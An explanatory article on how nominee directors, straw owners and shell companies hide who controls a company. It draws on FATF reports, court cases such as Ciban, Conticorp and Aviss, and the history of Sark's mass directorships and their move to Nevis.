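# Nominee directors, straw owners and hired fronts: how control of a company is hidden and traced

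## What is a nominee, and what does the hired person supply?

A nominee is a person or company that acts as a director or shareholder on someone else's instructions. The nominee's name goes on the record, and the person giving the instructions, the principal, usually stays off it. The arrangement is lawful in most countries, and a good deal of ordinary finance depends on it. It also lets people facing a court ban, a tax bill, a criminal investigation or economic sanctions keep control of companies and property that appear to belong to someone else.

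Much of the vocabulary comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Countries vary those standards when they write them into their own law, so a national court may define the terms slightly differently.

### Companies, directors and owners

A company is a legal person. *Unmasking Control*, a guide from the International Monetary Fund (Berkhout and Fernando, 2022), gives FATF's definition of a legal person as any entity other than a human being that can form a permanent customer relationship with a bank or otherwise own property. A human being is called a natural person. Suppose Larch Freight Ltd, an invented haulage firm, has three lorries. The company owns them, not any human being, and it can sell them, borrow against them or sue whoever damages them.

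A company can act only through people. Directors run the business. They approve contracts, open the bank account, sign the accounts and owe the company duties of care and honesty. Shareholders own the company, collect any dividends and vote on the most important decisions, which usually include who the directors are. In a small firm one person often fills both roles, but the roles are separate, so a principal who wants to stay hidden may need a stand-in for each.

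The legal owner is the person or company named on the share register or title deed. The beneficial owner is the natural person, meaning a human rather than a company, who ultimately owns or controls the company or asset. Berkhout and Fernando's definition also includes the person on whose behalf someone else carries out a transaction. Any number of companies can stand between the legal and beneficial owners, so banks and registers apply a stepwise test to identify the beneficial owner.

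The "or" in "owns or controls" matters a great deal. Knobel complains in *Beneficial ownership definitions* that many registers have in practice turned the phrase into "controlling ownership", with a threshold of more than 25 per cent of the shares. If one person holds 30 per cent of a company and another holds 70, both cross the threshold, though the first can never outvote the second. A person with no shares may still run the company through a power of attorney (a document that authorises one person to act for another), contracts, or influence over a relative.

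His most striking example comes from China, which restricts foreign ownership in industries such as telecommunications and internet platforms. Chinese owners hold the operating company. A second company, owned by foreigners, lends it money secured by its assets, acquires an option to buy it, holds a power of attorney over the shareholders' votes, and can collect all of its pre-tax income as fees for services. The foreign investors get almost everything a shareholder would, although they own no shares in the operating company. The share register lists the legal owners, but a reader would learn very little from it about who controls the company.

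### Nominees, straw owners and trustees

FATF calls the person behind a nominee the "nominator". "Principal" is the wider term, because it also covers someone who controls a house or a yacht through a stand-in with no company involved. A nominee director, in Berkhout and Fernando's glossary, routinely carries out a director's functions on the principal's direct or indirect instructions. A nominee shareholder votes as the principal directs, receives dividends on the principal's behalf, or both. *Revision to Recommendation 24, Part IV* (2024), a briefing from CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart, states that a nominee director is never the beneficial owner. A company that names its nominee director as its beneficial owner has therefore made a false statement, even if the nominee agreed to it.

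A business supplies a formal nominee for a fee, under a written contract. The business is typically a corporate service provider, which forms companies and supplies them with addresses, directors or shareholders. (FATF calls these firms trust and company service providers.) An informal nominee lends a name without such a contract. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by FATF and the Egmont Group, an international network of financial intelligence units, calls informal nominees "straw men" and gives spouses, children, extended family and business associates as examples. A recruited stranger can do the same job. In practice, the two kinds of nominee differ mostly in the records they leave. A formal nominee leaves a contract, invoices and a client file in which the provider should have recorded the principal, while an informal one, such as the principal's brother, may leave none of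 these.

A straw owner also claims to be the asset's true owner. A formal nominee shareholder can tell a bank whose shares she holds without ending the arrangement, but a straw owner who tells the truth is no longer useful to the principal.

Trustees resemble nominees but have a different role. In a trust, a settlor transfers assets to a trustee, who becomes their legal owner and must manage them for the beneficiaries under the terms of a deed. A trustee owes duties to the beneficiaries and is supposed to exercise independent judgement, whereas a nominee follows instructions. But Knobel points out that the settlor may also be a beneficiary, and may own or direct the company that serves as trustee, in which case one person fills all three roles. Such a trustee is in practice a nominee.

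FATF and the Egmont Group analysed 106 case studies from 34 jurisdictions and found nominees, especially informal ones, in a large majority of them. Because authorities supplied these cases as examples of concealment, they show how people hide ownership but not what share of nominees hide anything. They also leave out schemes that nobody detected. The cases are still useful for understanding the role of service providers, who were the most common professional intermediaries in the sample but seldom appeared to have designed the scheme. They mostly carried out orders from a client or another intermediary, often in a different country.

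### Shell, front and shelf companies

Companies, like people, can be stand-ins. A shell company has no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business or employees. A front company has a real or apparent business that disguises something else. A shelf company is one that somebody formed and left dormant, with inactive directors and shareholders, often to sell it to a buyer who wants an older registration date.

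Larch Freight is none of these as long as its drivers haul freight and its accounts record that work. If it had no lorries, drivers or customers, it would be a shell. If it hauled freight but also booked drug money as haulage fees, it would be a front. Being a shell is not in itself an offence. For example, a company that two partners have formed for a deal they have not yet closed is a shell.

Shell companies appeared most often in the FATF and Egmont Group cases. Front companies and bearer shares were less common. A bearer share belongs to whoever physically holds the certificate. No register has to name the holder, so a nominee shareholder may not be needed. Where the owner of shares must be registered, a principal who wants to stay hidden needs to register them in someone else's name.

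### What the hired person supplies

Suppose a woman called Marta wants to control Larch Freight from abroad. The law where the company will operate requires at least one resident director, and the bank wants to meet a director before it opens an account. A court in her home country has banned Marta from directing companies. She finds three people. Tomas, who lives locally and works for a corporate service provider, becomes the director. Her cousin Ines holds the shares. Karel, a driver, takes title to the lorry yard and will tell anyone who asks that he bought it with his own savings.

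A hired person can supply a name, a signature, a local residence, a clean record, physical attendance, and someone to hold liable. Marta does not need all six from each helper.

| | Tomas, nominee director | Ines, nominee shareholder | Karel, straw owner of the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | On the company register | On the share register | On the title deed |
| Signature | Contracts, accounts, bank forms | Share transfers, shareholder votes | Deed of purchase |
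| Local residence | Essential | Not needed | Helpful, since it makes his story likelier |
| Clean record | No ban on directing; passes the bank's checks | Passes the bank's checks | Passes the checks on the sale |
| Attendance | Meeting at the bank | Rarely | Signing of the deed, where the law requires it in person |
| Liability | A director's legal duties, and fines for missed filings | Little beyond the price of the shares, unless she lies about whose they are | Property taxes, and prosecution if he lies to officials |

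None of these six things is a skill. Tomas doesn't need to know anything about haulage, and Karel doesn't need money, only a believable explanation of where the money came from.

Some of the six are much easier to replace than others. A company can supply the name, because FATF's definition allows a nominee to be a legal person, and some countries permit one company to serve as a director of another. But a human being still has to sign for the corporate nominee, and a company cannot go to a bank in person. Presence requirements are rules under which a human being must exist, be identifiable, live in a particular place, sign or attend before a legal step is valid. They are the main reason principals hire people instead of just stacking one company on top of another.

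A clean record is valuable because it contains nothing that would disqualify the nominee. FATF and the Egmont Group note that nominees help principals get round limits on who may own a company and bans on who may direct one, which works only if the limit or ban does not apply to the nominee. A clean record is also the only item on the list that working as a nominee can destroy. After a scandal Tomas still has a name, a signature and a local address, but banks will view all three differently.

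Unlike the other things Tomas supplies, liability is useful to the state, creditors and injured third parties, not to Marta herself. A legislature that requires a resident director presumably wants somebody within reach of its courts. Marta gains indirectly, because Tomas is the first person they pursue. He may not be worth suing, though, since a director with few assets can satisfy the letter of the rule and leave creditors no better off.

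### Lawful uses

Many people who use nominees have nothing to hide. Resident-director rules alone create a steady demand, since a foreign firm that opens a two-person office in a country where it has no senior staff has reason to hire a local director. Berkhout and Fernando's glossary gives "resident director" as another name for a nominee director. Some parent companies also put one of their employees on the boards of a dozen subsidiaries to vote as the parent wishes. Brokers commonly hold clients' shares in the name of a nominee company, so that the share register doesn't have to change with every trade, and record in their own books which client owns what.

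*Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022), a response to a FATF consultation by Tax Justice Network, a campaign group critical of nominees, accepts that nominee directors may still be necessary "in very specific circumstances", such as when institutional investors or a group of shareholders have the right to appoint one board member. The group would still require the director to hold a licence and the authorities to record the investor and the investor's beneficial owners. The FATF consultation paper in Corruption Watch's *R24 Beneficial Ownership Public Consultation* (2021) asks whether the proposed rules on nominees would unduly restrict institutional investors and other legitimate users.

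Privacy is a harder case than the other lawful uses of nominees. A founder with a stalker has a good reason to keep her name and address off a public website. A developer buying adjoining plots also has a good reason to stay anonymous, because the last seller might otherwise triple the price. FATF and the Egmont Group doubted in 2018 whether nominee services were still worth having, because criminals exploit them so often. But the parent company, the broker's clients and the investor with a board seat can be listed in a government file without harm to their arrangements, and so can the founder if the file is closed to the public. It is difficult to think of a lawful use that depends on deceiving the bank or the state.

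### Where concealment begins

Using a nominee therefore becomes concealment only when someone with a right to know who controls the company gets a false answer or no answer. This may be a court, a tax office, a company register, or a bank carrying out customer due diligence, the checks it must make on who its client is and who controls that client.

If Marta were not banned, and Tomas's employer, the bank and the register all knew that she owned Larch Freight, Tomas would be an ordinary resident director and Ines an ordinary nominee shareholder. If Ines told the bank that the shares were her own, she would become a straw owner, even though every signature on the company's papers could be the same. This is why countries that tighten the rules mostly require nominees to disclose their principal or hold a licence, and why a ban on nominees does little by itself to stop a cousin from posing as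 the owner.

Marta's ban matters because in many countries a person under such an order may not run a company through somebody else either. Full disclosure would show the court that she had broken the order without making her position lawful, so her scheme depends on secrecy.

The helpers may not understand any of this. FATF and the Egmont Group judged about half of the professional intermediaries in their cases to be complicit, though the figure is rough because complicity was not always clear from the case files. The rest were negligent or did not know whom they were helping.

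Sanctions give some principals an even stronger motive than a director's ban does. They are legal restrictions that a government or international body places on dealings with particular people, companies or countries. An asset freeze, one common form, leaves the target as owner but forbids anyone under that authority's jurisdiction to move the target's assets or give the target funds. A freeze works only if banks and officials can tell which assets are the target's. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) therefore lists sanctions evaders, alongside organised criminals and the corrupt, among those its tougher ownership standards should prevent from using anonymous shell companies.

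Few principals, whether or not they are under sanctions, trust their stand-ins completely. In most of the FATF and Egmont Group cases, the beneficial owner combined some direct control with control through intermediaries. The owner relied on other people alone in only a limited number of cases. Marta would be unusual if she left the bank account entirely to Tomas.

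## How does a hidden principal keep control of a company that someone else signs for?

Marta has good reason to keep control of the bank account. Once Tomas becomes Larch Freight's director, he has a director's full legal powers, whatever they have agreed in private. He can sell the lorries, borrow against them or stop answering her calls. Ines can sell the shares, and Karel can mortgage the yard. Any of them might talk to the police. Marta can't easily take them to court, since she would have to admit that she broke her ban.

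*Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) describes a trade-off between secrecy and control. In its account, a nominee director publicly takes on legal powers and hands them back to the hidden principal through private papers. The principal needs those papers if the nominee turns on her, but they are also what an investigator most wants to find. Nielson and Sharman are political scientists who wrote for StAR, a World Bank and United Nations programme for recovering stolen assets, and they formed several such companies themselves as research.

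### Papers that control the director

The nominee agreement, the written contract between a formal nominee and the principal, lets the principal sue for breach if the nominee disobeys instructions. It is often the most useful single document in an investigator's file, because it normally identifies both parties and shows who could give orders. It doesn't prove wrongdoing, since Tomas's employer would have one for every honest client too.

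A power of attorney gives more practical control. Tomas, acting for the company, authorises Marta to sign on its behalf, and she can then sell a lorry without asking him. Nielson and Sharman report that company registers rarely if ever mention these documents, and that lawyer-client confidentiality may keep them from the authorities if the holder is a lawyer. They describe a Canadian nominee who signed blank, undated powers of attorney, which let people she had never met act in her name. A power of attorney, like those journalists have found in leaked files, proves that the holder could act for the company, but not that the holder owned it. Providers in Eastern Europe often told Nielson and Sharman that a foreign owner had to grant one to a local agent just to form a company. How broad the power was and how the holder used it therefore matter more than its existence.

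One of the two researchers also formed an English company whose nominee director gave him a signed, undated resignation letter. He could dismiss her at any time by filling in the date, even one in the past. Backdating the letter might help a principal disown a document the nominee had signed, though it could not remove that document from a bank's files. Lenders who take a company's shares as security sometimes ask for undated resignations too, so the letter is stronger evidence of a hidden principal when no loan explains it.

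The owner and director of that English company also indemnified each other, each promising not to sue the other for damage to the company or its assets. An indemnity makes the job easier to accept, but its value depends on the person who gave it. Tomas could collect from Marta only if he could find her, and to enforce the promise he would have to reveal whom he worked for. It wouldn't protect him from creditors, because they never agreed to it. To an investigator, an indemnity suggests that both sides expected the director to sign things he had not judged for himself.

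### Papers that control the shares and the money

Ines's shares need different papers. In a declaration of trust, she would state that she holds them for Marta. Under English law and the many systems derived from it, the dividends and sale proceeds would then belong to Marta, and Ines's own creditors could not normally take the shares if she went bankrupt. The declaration protects Marta's ownership better than any other paper, but no other paper is more damaging to Marta if it is discovered, because it names her as the owner. If Ines had told the bank that the shares were her own, the declaration would also show that she had lied.

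Ines might also sign a share transfer form and leave the buyer's name and the date blank. Marta could then move the shares to a new nominee without Ines's help. An investigator would want to know why Marta had the form in her desk, though the form doesn't show who the real owner is. As with the resignation letter, a lender with security over the shares could have an innocent reason for holding one.

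Bank signing rights may matter more than any of these documents, because they let the principal move money without first having to prove ownership. Some providers don't let their nominees deal with banks. A Hong Kong firm told Nielson and Sharman that clients could not use its nominees to open accounts and that the service existed only to keep owners' names off the public record. The bank would then deal with the real owner or someone else other than the nominee. A provider operating in the United States and Seychelles offered a much more secretive option, a ready-made company whose bank account already had a nominee signatory. The buyer would receive the user name, password and security tokens. The bank's forms would name the nominee, but its login records and payment instructions might still lead to the person using the account.

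A loan can make the shares hardly worth stealing. Suppose Larch Freight has assets worth 500,000 euros and owes 480,000 to another company that Marta controls, with the lorries as security. Ines's shares are then worth about 20,000 euros. If Marta also has an option to buy them for 100 euros, Ines has very little to gain by claiming them as her own, and Marta can call in the loan if Ines tries.

A secured loan, unlike a declaration of trust, has an obvious commercial explanation, so its terms reveal more than its existence does. The Chinese structure that Knobel describes uses a loan without interest, which an ordinary lender would expect, and the option price usually equals the loan amount. Knobel also cites research by Henry Hu and Bernard Black on hedge funds that held an economic interest in shares without the votes but could acquire the votes when they wanted them. Until they did, the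 shareholder records gave little sign of their influence.

Knobel proposes making such contracts unenforceable unless the parties register them. A principal would then have to choose between keeping a contract secret and being able to enforce it in court. The proposal would have less effect on arrangements that nobody intends to take to court.

### Control without paper

Many principals rely on kinship, pay, fear or dependence instead of a formal agreement. A nominee may obey because the principal paid for her education or employs her brother. Knobel thinks it may be impossible to prove family influence when the relative giving the orders has no shares or votes. But searching the nominee's family and close associates gives an investigator a short list of suspects. *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a briefing from Nevis's financial regulator, the FSRC, warns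 that informal arrangements are a money-laundering risk in countries without specific laws on nominees, because the arrangements exist only in practice.

A hidden principal can pay for a stand-in's loyalty. When Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants for a client who wanted complete secrecy, a provider in Vanuatu offered a "nominee beneficial owner", someone in Australia with a clean reputation who would tell the bank that they owned the business. The provider estimated a fee of 2,800 US dollars on top of the formation fees, plus 0.5 per cent of the money passing through the account, which would be 50,000 dollars on a turnover of 10 million. The provider justified the charge by the risk to the stand-in, but the principal would also be taking a risk, because a stand-in who has persuaded the bank that she owns the money is well placed to keep it.

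According to Nielson and Sharman, nominees who had helped Ferdinand Marcos, the former dictator of the Philippines, launder embezzled wealth in Switzerland apparently took control of much of it after he died, against his relatives' wishes. The nominees' loyalty to Marcos, or fear of him, did not necessarily extend to his heirs.

A nominee can also refuse orders for the principal's own good. A lawyer who served as a nominee director told one of the researchers that the company's owner had a breakdown and began giving instructions that would have harmed both himself and the company. The lawyer ignored them until the owner recovered. The researchers point out that the lawyer could as easily have had the breakdown. The owner would then have faced a long and expensive legal fight, and could not have undone the lawyer's decisions by arguing that the lawyer was only a nominee.

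### The go-between who sold the land

Alberto Byington lost property through the arrangement that hid his ownership. Mendelsohn, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, recounts that in 1997 Byington authorised his friend and business associate Henrique de Moura Costa to acquire Spectacular, a British Virgin Islands company that owned five parcels of land. A lawyer held its 5,000 bearer shares for Byington. Citco, a corporate service provider, was the company's registered agent, and a Citco subsidiary was its only director.

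Byington refused to sign a management agreement with Citco because he wanted to stay hidden, according to XXIV's *Ciban Management Corporation v Citco*, a case note from a London barristers' chambers. Costa passed on all of Byington's instructions instead. After about two years, Costa told Citco and the director to issue a power of attorney that let a Brazilian lawyer sell the land. The director issued it, and the lawyer sold the land without Byington's knowledge. RK's *Ciban Management Corporation Appellant v Citco BVI Ltd and another* (2020) reports that Costa used the proceeds to pay off debts that Byington owed him.

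The company, which had by then merged into another called Ciban, sued Citco and the director for carelessness. The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, rejected the claim in *Ciban Management Corporation v Citco (BVI) Ltd and another* (2020). The dispute depended partly on ostensible authority, the rule that someone who makes another person appear to be his agent may be bound by what that agent does. Byington had run the company through Costa and had given the director no reason to think that this instruction was different. Conventus Law (2020), a legal news service, reports that the judges declined to make the director bear the risk of Costa's disloyalty.

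Byington had bearer shares and an obedient director, but he still lost the land because the director took its orders from Costa. Costa was neither the director nor a shareholder, so this is not quite a case of a nominee keeping the asset. A signed agreement could have required Byington's approval for a sale, but it would also have connected him to the company.

### Why "only following instructions" is a poor defence

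Ciban's director escaped liability although it had done as it was told. Michael Taylor, the sole director of Interamerican Asset Management Fund, was in a much worse position. The fund was a Bahamian company that presented itself as an independent investment fund. Its money came from people in Ecuador who had deposited it with an offshore bank in the Conticorp group, which the Ortega Trujillo family controlled.

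The group's banks ran into serious trouble in late 1995. In three transactions between December 1995 and March 1996, Taylor signed over cash, loans and shareholdings with a face value of about US$192 million to Conticorp, the group's parent company. In return, the fund received shares, or certificates representing shares, in the failing banks' holding company. The Bahamian courts accepted the transactions as honest, but the Privy Council reversed their decisions in *Central Bank of Ecuador and others v Conticorp SA and others* (2015).

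The court held that a nominee director may not surrender his judgement to someone else, "however paltry the amount he may be paid" (quoted in vLex's *Central Bank Of Ecuador And Others v Conticorp SA And Others*). Taylor, the nominee director, was paid 2,500 dollars a year. According to a commentary published by Mondaq, he would have breached his duties even if every instruction had benefited the fund, because he never considered whether it did. Nor did it help him that he didn't know what the assets were worth. Because he had simply obeyed, the court treated him as knowing what the people instructing him knew.

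The fund sued Conticorp and three of the Ortega brothers for dishonestly helping Taylor to breach his duties. It did not sue Taylor himself, who could hardly have repaid such a sum. In such a claim, a court asks what the defendants knew and then judges their conduct by ordinary standards of honesty, even if their own were lower. The fund won the right to recover 191 million dollars, according to JHA's *Privy Council reverses findings of fact in dishonesty case*. The controllers had meant the nominee to distance them from the decisions, but his breach of duty became the basis of the case against them.

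Obedience excused one director but not the other, seemingly because of whose property was at stake. Spectacular did not trade and only held Byington's assets, so apparent consent from its sole owner counted for a great deal. Taylor's fund held money that had come from depositors, and the people giving him orders were on the other side of the deal, so nobody could reasonably treat their approval as a substitute for his own judgement.

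Nielson and Sharman found that nominee directors of British companies were unlikely to be punished for neglecting their duties, especially if they lived abroad.

### When the principal counts as a director

English law can also treat the person behind the nominee as a director. Mr Justice Lewison set out the two main ways this can happen in *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Aviss & Ors* (2006), a High Court case under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986.

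A shadow director is a person "in accordance with whose directions or instructions" the company's directors "are accustomed to act". The Act makes an exception for advice given in a professional capacity, so a solicitor whose clients always follow her advice is not a shadow director for that reason alone. The Court of Appeal read the definition broadly in *Deverell*. A person can be a shadow director without controlling everything the company does, even if the directors think about an instruction before they follow it. In many cases it is enough to prove what the person told the directors and what the directors then did.

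A de facto director acts as a director without a valid appointment. The Act covers anyone "occupying the position of a director, by whatever name called", and the courts look for functions that only a director could properly perform. They ask, among other things, whether the person made major decisions, saw the management accounts or used the title. In the Ciban case, Citco was not a de facto director because it had only supplied corporate agency services.

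The *Aviss* case arose from the collapse of three heating and electrical contractors that owed nearly 19.5 million pounds more than they had. John Aviss owned all the shares in the parent company, Mea. He had signed a form consenting to be its director but claimed he hadn't realised he was one. The judge did not believe him. His associate Bill Berry had never been formally appointed a director of any of the three. Berry was in much the same position as Marta, because a court had banned him from directing companies for five years after he admitted trading with intent to defraud creditors and managing a company while bankrupt.

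Directors of the companies gave evidence that Berry decided which creditors to pay, and minutes of a board meeting in May 2001 record him changing the order of priority. He was not a director himself, but he told one director that two others "will do what they are told". One of those two later resigned, writing that he could no longer serve as "a puppet director". Berry described his own role differently, at one point calling himself a "marriage broker" and at another a banker.

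Lewison thought one person could be both kinds of director at once, running one part of a business openly and giving the board orders about another. He also rejected Berry's complaint that the government should have prosecuted him for breaking his ban instead of bringing a civil case. The ban covered any direct or indirect part in managing a company, so a prosecutor would not have had to prove that Berry acted as a director. Marta could likewise break her ban without becoming a shadow director.

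Courts do not always treat obedience as proof of control. Knobel cites a law firm's account of the *Esteem* case in Jersey, in which trustees had agreed to every known request from the trust's settlor, Sheikh Fahad. The court still held that he did not control the trust, because trustees who consider each request in good faith may find them all reasonable. The legal question differed from the one in *Aviss*, but under *Deverell* a person instructing directors would not have been protected just because the directors thought before they complied.

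## How did a few people come to direct thousands of companies?

A nominee director who has to think about what he signs can properly serve only a limited number of companies. But in the late 1990s, three residents of Sark, a Channel Island with 575 inhabitants, each appeared to hold between 1,600 and 3,000 directorships. The island's trade in directors became known as the "Sark Lark". The figures come from *Review of Financial Regulation in the Crown Dependencies* (Edwards, 1998), which the British government commissioned from a former Treasury official. The report mainly covered Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, which belong to the British Crown but are not part of the United Kingdom and make their own tax and company laws. Sark has its own legislature but comes under Guernsey's financial regulator.

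### Why a Sark director was worth paying for

Sark had no tax and no company law. A company's tax residence can depend on where its directors run it, so a company with Sark directors could claim to be resident there to avoid tax.

In the 1980s, Jersey and Guernsey companies with foreign owners could claim exemption from local tax if their directors managed them from somewhere else. They appointed two Sark residents as directors and held their board meetings on Sark, which created what Edwards calls a "fiction" of outside management. Jersey and Guernsey ended the practice by letting exempt companies hold their meetings in their own islands.

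Most of the directorships Edwards traced in his review were in non-resident Isle of Man companies, which owners registered on the island but managed from elsewhere. Owners paid a flat duty of £750 a year instead of Manx income tax, and a couple of Sark directors added around £100 a year. There were 10,398 such companies in January 1998. The Isle of Man did not require them to disclose their real owners, and Sark required no information. An owner might still owe tax in his own country, but the tax office there would first have to discover that he owned the company.

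Some companies paid only to appear to be on Sark. According to The Irish Times' *Report urges Channel Islands to tighten rules*, islanders had been answering telephone calls for businesses based elsewhere. In 1998 Guernsey made it an offence to misrepresent where a person lived, so a company could no longer lawfully pretend that its directors were on Sark, but the law did not affect directors who did live there.

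### How the fee business worked

Sark residents used to meet visitors off the ferry and offer to act as directors, according to The Irish Times' *Residents are tops in Sark Lark money spinner*. By the late 1990s most customers came through banks, accountants and company formation agents. Mr Brannam, chairman of the island's association of directors, told the newspaper that members accepted business only from established intermediaries and expected them to explain what each company was for. A Sark director therefore depended heavily on what the intermediary chose to tell him.

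Brannam estimated that a typical resident in the business earned between £20,000 and £40,000 a year. The price Edwards gives works out at about £50 per director, so earning that much would take between 400 and 800 companies. Someone who charged more would need far fewer. *Stamping out the Sark Lark* (Piggott, 1999), an article in The Independent, reports fees between £50 and £400 for one well-known director.

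Low fees gave directors a reason to take on more companies, and on Sark nothing limited the number. Each extra company took little work if the owner ran it himself. Edwards had heard that some Sark directors signed general powers of attorney and undated resignation letters. Nielson and Sharman later obtained the same kinds of documents from other providers.

### How many directorships were there?

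Edwards estimated that Sark residents held around 15,000 directorships or more. The top three people would have held between a third and three-fifths of these. Another 16 appeared to have more than 135 each, and 30 more had between 15 and 100. Together, these 49 people made up about one in twelve of Sark's population.

Edwards warned that his figures were "no more than broad orders of magnitude". He had left out companies registered in the Caribbean because he could not readily get the information, and he may have counted some companies that no longer existed. A press article, *Doors open to reveal secret world of Britain's offshore tax havens* (Lashmar and Burrell, 1998), reported that Sark had 23,000 companies. The gap between the two figures is probably wider than it looks, because Edwards counted 15,000 directorships, and many companies had two Sark directors, so his figure might represent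 only half as many companies. Lashmar and Burrell don't explain where their number came from, so Edwards's figure is safer to use.

### The case against Philip Crowshaw

The best known of the Sark directors was Philip Crowshaw (spelled Croshaw in The Irish Times). Lashmar and Burrell credit him with 3,000 British, Irish and Manx directorships and an entry in the *Guinness Book of Records*. Piggott puts the total at 3,378 companies by January 1999. The Irish Times reported 2,041 directorships in British companies alone, but Piggott says Crowshaw held positions in about 1,300 UK companies at the time of his ban. Some of the difference may reflect real changes in the number of directorships he held, since Edwards noticed that Sark's companies came and went quickly.

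One of the companies was Oldham Vehicle Contracts, a car hire firm that collapsed with debts of £570,000. The Department of Trade and Industry alleged that Crowshaw had acted as a front for the real director, whom a court had already disqualified. Crowshaw offered no defence, and in January 1999 the High Court in Manchester banned him from directing UK companies. Piggott reports that Crowshaw was also convicted of five offences connected with another of his companies, Invincible Industrial Chemicals, though he knew nothing about what it had done.

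It was legal to hold thousands of directorships, but the objection was that Crowshaw accepted the office and ignored its duties. Edwards explains that under the law of the islands and the UK, directors remained personally responsible even when the company gave somebody else the power to make contracts. Piggott quotes his complaint about Sark residents "passing all directors' duties to the owners of the company". Directors could let the owners do the work, but still had to answer for how the owners did it.

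Guernsey's regulator had recently hired Talmai Morgan, a former criminal barrister, to supervise the island's trust and company businesses. He thought the number of appointments was itself evidence, because nobody who intended to do the job properly would accept so many. Morgan borrowed the British case files and applied for a second ban, which the Guernsey court granted in June 1999.

The second ban ended only five of Crowshaw's directorships. He may have kept more than 2,000 others in Dublin and the Isle of Man, where neither order applied. The Manx authorities said they were considering their position. They had already acted against John Solly, whose disqualification covered 1,810 Isle of Man companies, after a similar decision in the UK.

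### An hour a year for each company

Someone who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year works 1,920 hours. With 2,000 directorships, that leaves about 58 minutes a year for each company. Crowshaw, with 3,378 companies, would have had 34 minutes for each.

If Tomas had 58 minutes a year for Larch Freight, he could read and sign its annual accounts, but he would have no time to ask why a customer had paid for a delivery that none of the three lorries made. He could spend longer on a company in trouble only by taking time from others. John Donnelly, another Sark director, served with his father on the board of Miltech, a Manx company accused of supplying weapons during the Rwandan civil war. Lashmar and Burrell report that Donnelly admitted he hadn't known what the company did, though he was not convinced it had dealt in arms.

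The calculation is less damning if a company only owns one flat, or if the director has a staff of accountants. Edwards therefore decided against a fixed limit and suggested that directors should perhaps have to consult the regulator once they had more than five trading companies from different groups, or more than 30 companies that only held assets. A director at those thresholds would have 384 hours a year for each trading company or 64 for each asset-holding company. A long list of directorships is a warning sign, and a much stronger one if the director works alone and the companies trade.

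### Licensing on Sark

Edwards proposed that Guernsey license everyone there who worked as a director by way of business. These directors would have to know each company's owners, activities and finances, and would remain responsible for these duties even if they delegated them. Jack Straw, the British Home Secretary, told Parliament that Guernsey's legislature had approved the policy on 31 May 2000 (Hansard, 2000).

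The resulting law covered Guernsey, Alderney and Sark. According to Ogier, an offshore law firm, it exempts individuals who direct six companies or fewer. Sark residents could still sit on the board of a friend's business, but anyone who wanted to sell hundreds of directorships needed a licence. The Royal Court of Guernsey's *Castle Company Management LLC and the Guernsey Financial Services Commission* (2004), a judgment under the new law, arose from an earlier case in Sark's own court, the Court of the Seneschal.

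Many islanders seem to have left the business before they needed a licence. One of them told Piggott that the number of Sark directors had fallen below 100 after the Manchester ruling, and Brannam expected fewer than 30 to remain when the law came into force. Enforcement continued long afterwards. *Guernsey bans Sark couple from director roles for 15 years* (Hastings, 2017) reports on a husband and wife who had gone to prison for carrying on regulated business without a licence and obstructing justice.

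### From Sark to Nevis

Some of the Sark directors took their work, which they called "the signing", abroad. The Guardian traced members of the group to Cyprus, Dubai, Vanuatu, Mauritius and Nevis, a Caribbean island of about 12,000 people.

Sarah Petre-Mears was one of those who moved to Nevis. *Meet the Queen of Nevis*, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists with the Guardian, found official records naming her as a director of more than 1,200 companies in the Caribbean, Ireland, New Zealand and the UK. Her business partner, Edward Petre-Mears, was a director of at least 1,100 more. The British register listed 12 addresses for her, many of them post office boxes or the offices of company formation agents. Only one, a cottage on Sark, appeared to be a home, and the couple had left the island more than a decade earlier.

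For years a courier brought her batches of company papers, which she signed for cash. She passed resolutions, allotted shares and helped to set up bank accounts. The companies' activities ranged from buying luxury property for Russians to running pornography and casino sites. ICIJ concluded that her directorships were a sham and that she did not appear to need to know much about the people behind the companies.

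Petre-Mears declined to discuss the allegations. John Parker, a British formation agent who used her as a nominee, said that she had acted genuinely and that every large financial institution used the same arrangement. He also said he would turn away any client he knew or suspected of planning a fraud.

Parker gave ICIJ the clearest evidence that regulation had moved the trade. He said the couple had homes on both islands because the British government was trying to stop the Sark Lark, and "they decided to do something about it before it was forced upon them." The government of Nevis had little reason to restrict the business. A spokeswoman for its premier called offshore business one of the reasons the islands were doing well and said that Britain's lost tax was not really a problem for Nevis.

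The move also shows that these clients were buying a name and a signature. Parker used Petre-Mears for companies registered in the British Virgin Islands, so she didn't need to live on Sark, and a courier could collect her signature from almost anywhere.

### Companies that direct other companies

A service provider can also use a company as the director. Suppose Tomas's employer forms Alder Directors Ltd, makes Tomas its only director and appoints it to the board of Larch Freight. Tomas still signs the papers, but on Alder's behalf. If he leaves, Alder can hire someone else without changing Larch Freight's entry on the register. In 1998, some places already restricted the practice. Jersey did not allow companies to act as directors, and the Isle of Man required every company incorporated there to have at least two human directors, though Guernsey allowed corporate directors.

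The High Court in London considered a similar arrangement in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Hall and Nuttall* (2006). Nuttall was the sole director of LDL, a company that sold administrative services, including serving as a director itself. LDL sat on the board of Mercury, which Hall and another director managed. LDL was convicted of failing to file returns or accounts for a number of companies, and Mercury went into liquidation. The government then tried to disqualify Hall and Nuttall.

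The government argued that Nuttall was responsible for LDL's failure to do anything. Mr Justice Evans-Lombe agreed that a person who controls a corporate director can become a de facto director of the company it serves. But the controller must cause the corporate director to take actions that would have made it a de facto director if nobody had formally appointed it. Nuttall completely controlled LDL, but neither he nor LDL had taken any such action, so he had never owed Mercury a duty to see that it kept proper accounts.

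LDL owed that duty because it had been formally appointed. According to Maitland Chambers' *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Hall & Nuttall*, a barristers' summary of the case, directors cannot avoid responsibility for a company's records by choosing not to take part in managing it. But by then LDL no longer existed. The judge banned Hall for four years, but the claim against Nuttall failed. Crowshaw had lost his British directorships for being inactive, but inactivity protected Nuttall because LDL, rather than Nuttall himself, held the seat on the board.

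The judge thought the public was still protected. If one corporate director was collecting appointments on a large scale, the government could ask a court to close it down in the public interest and then seek to disqualify the people who ran it. This would be slower than banning the person who signed.

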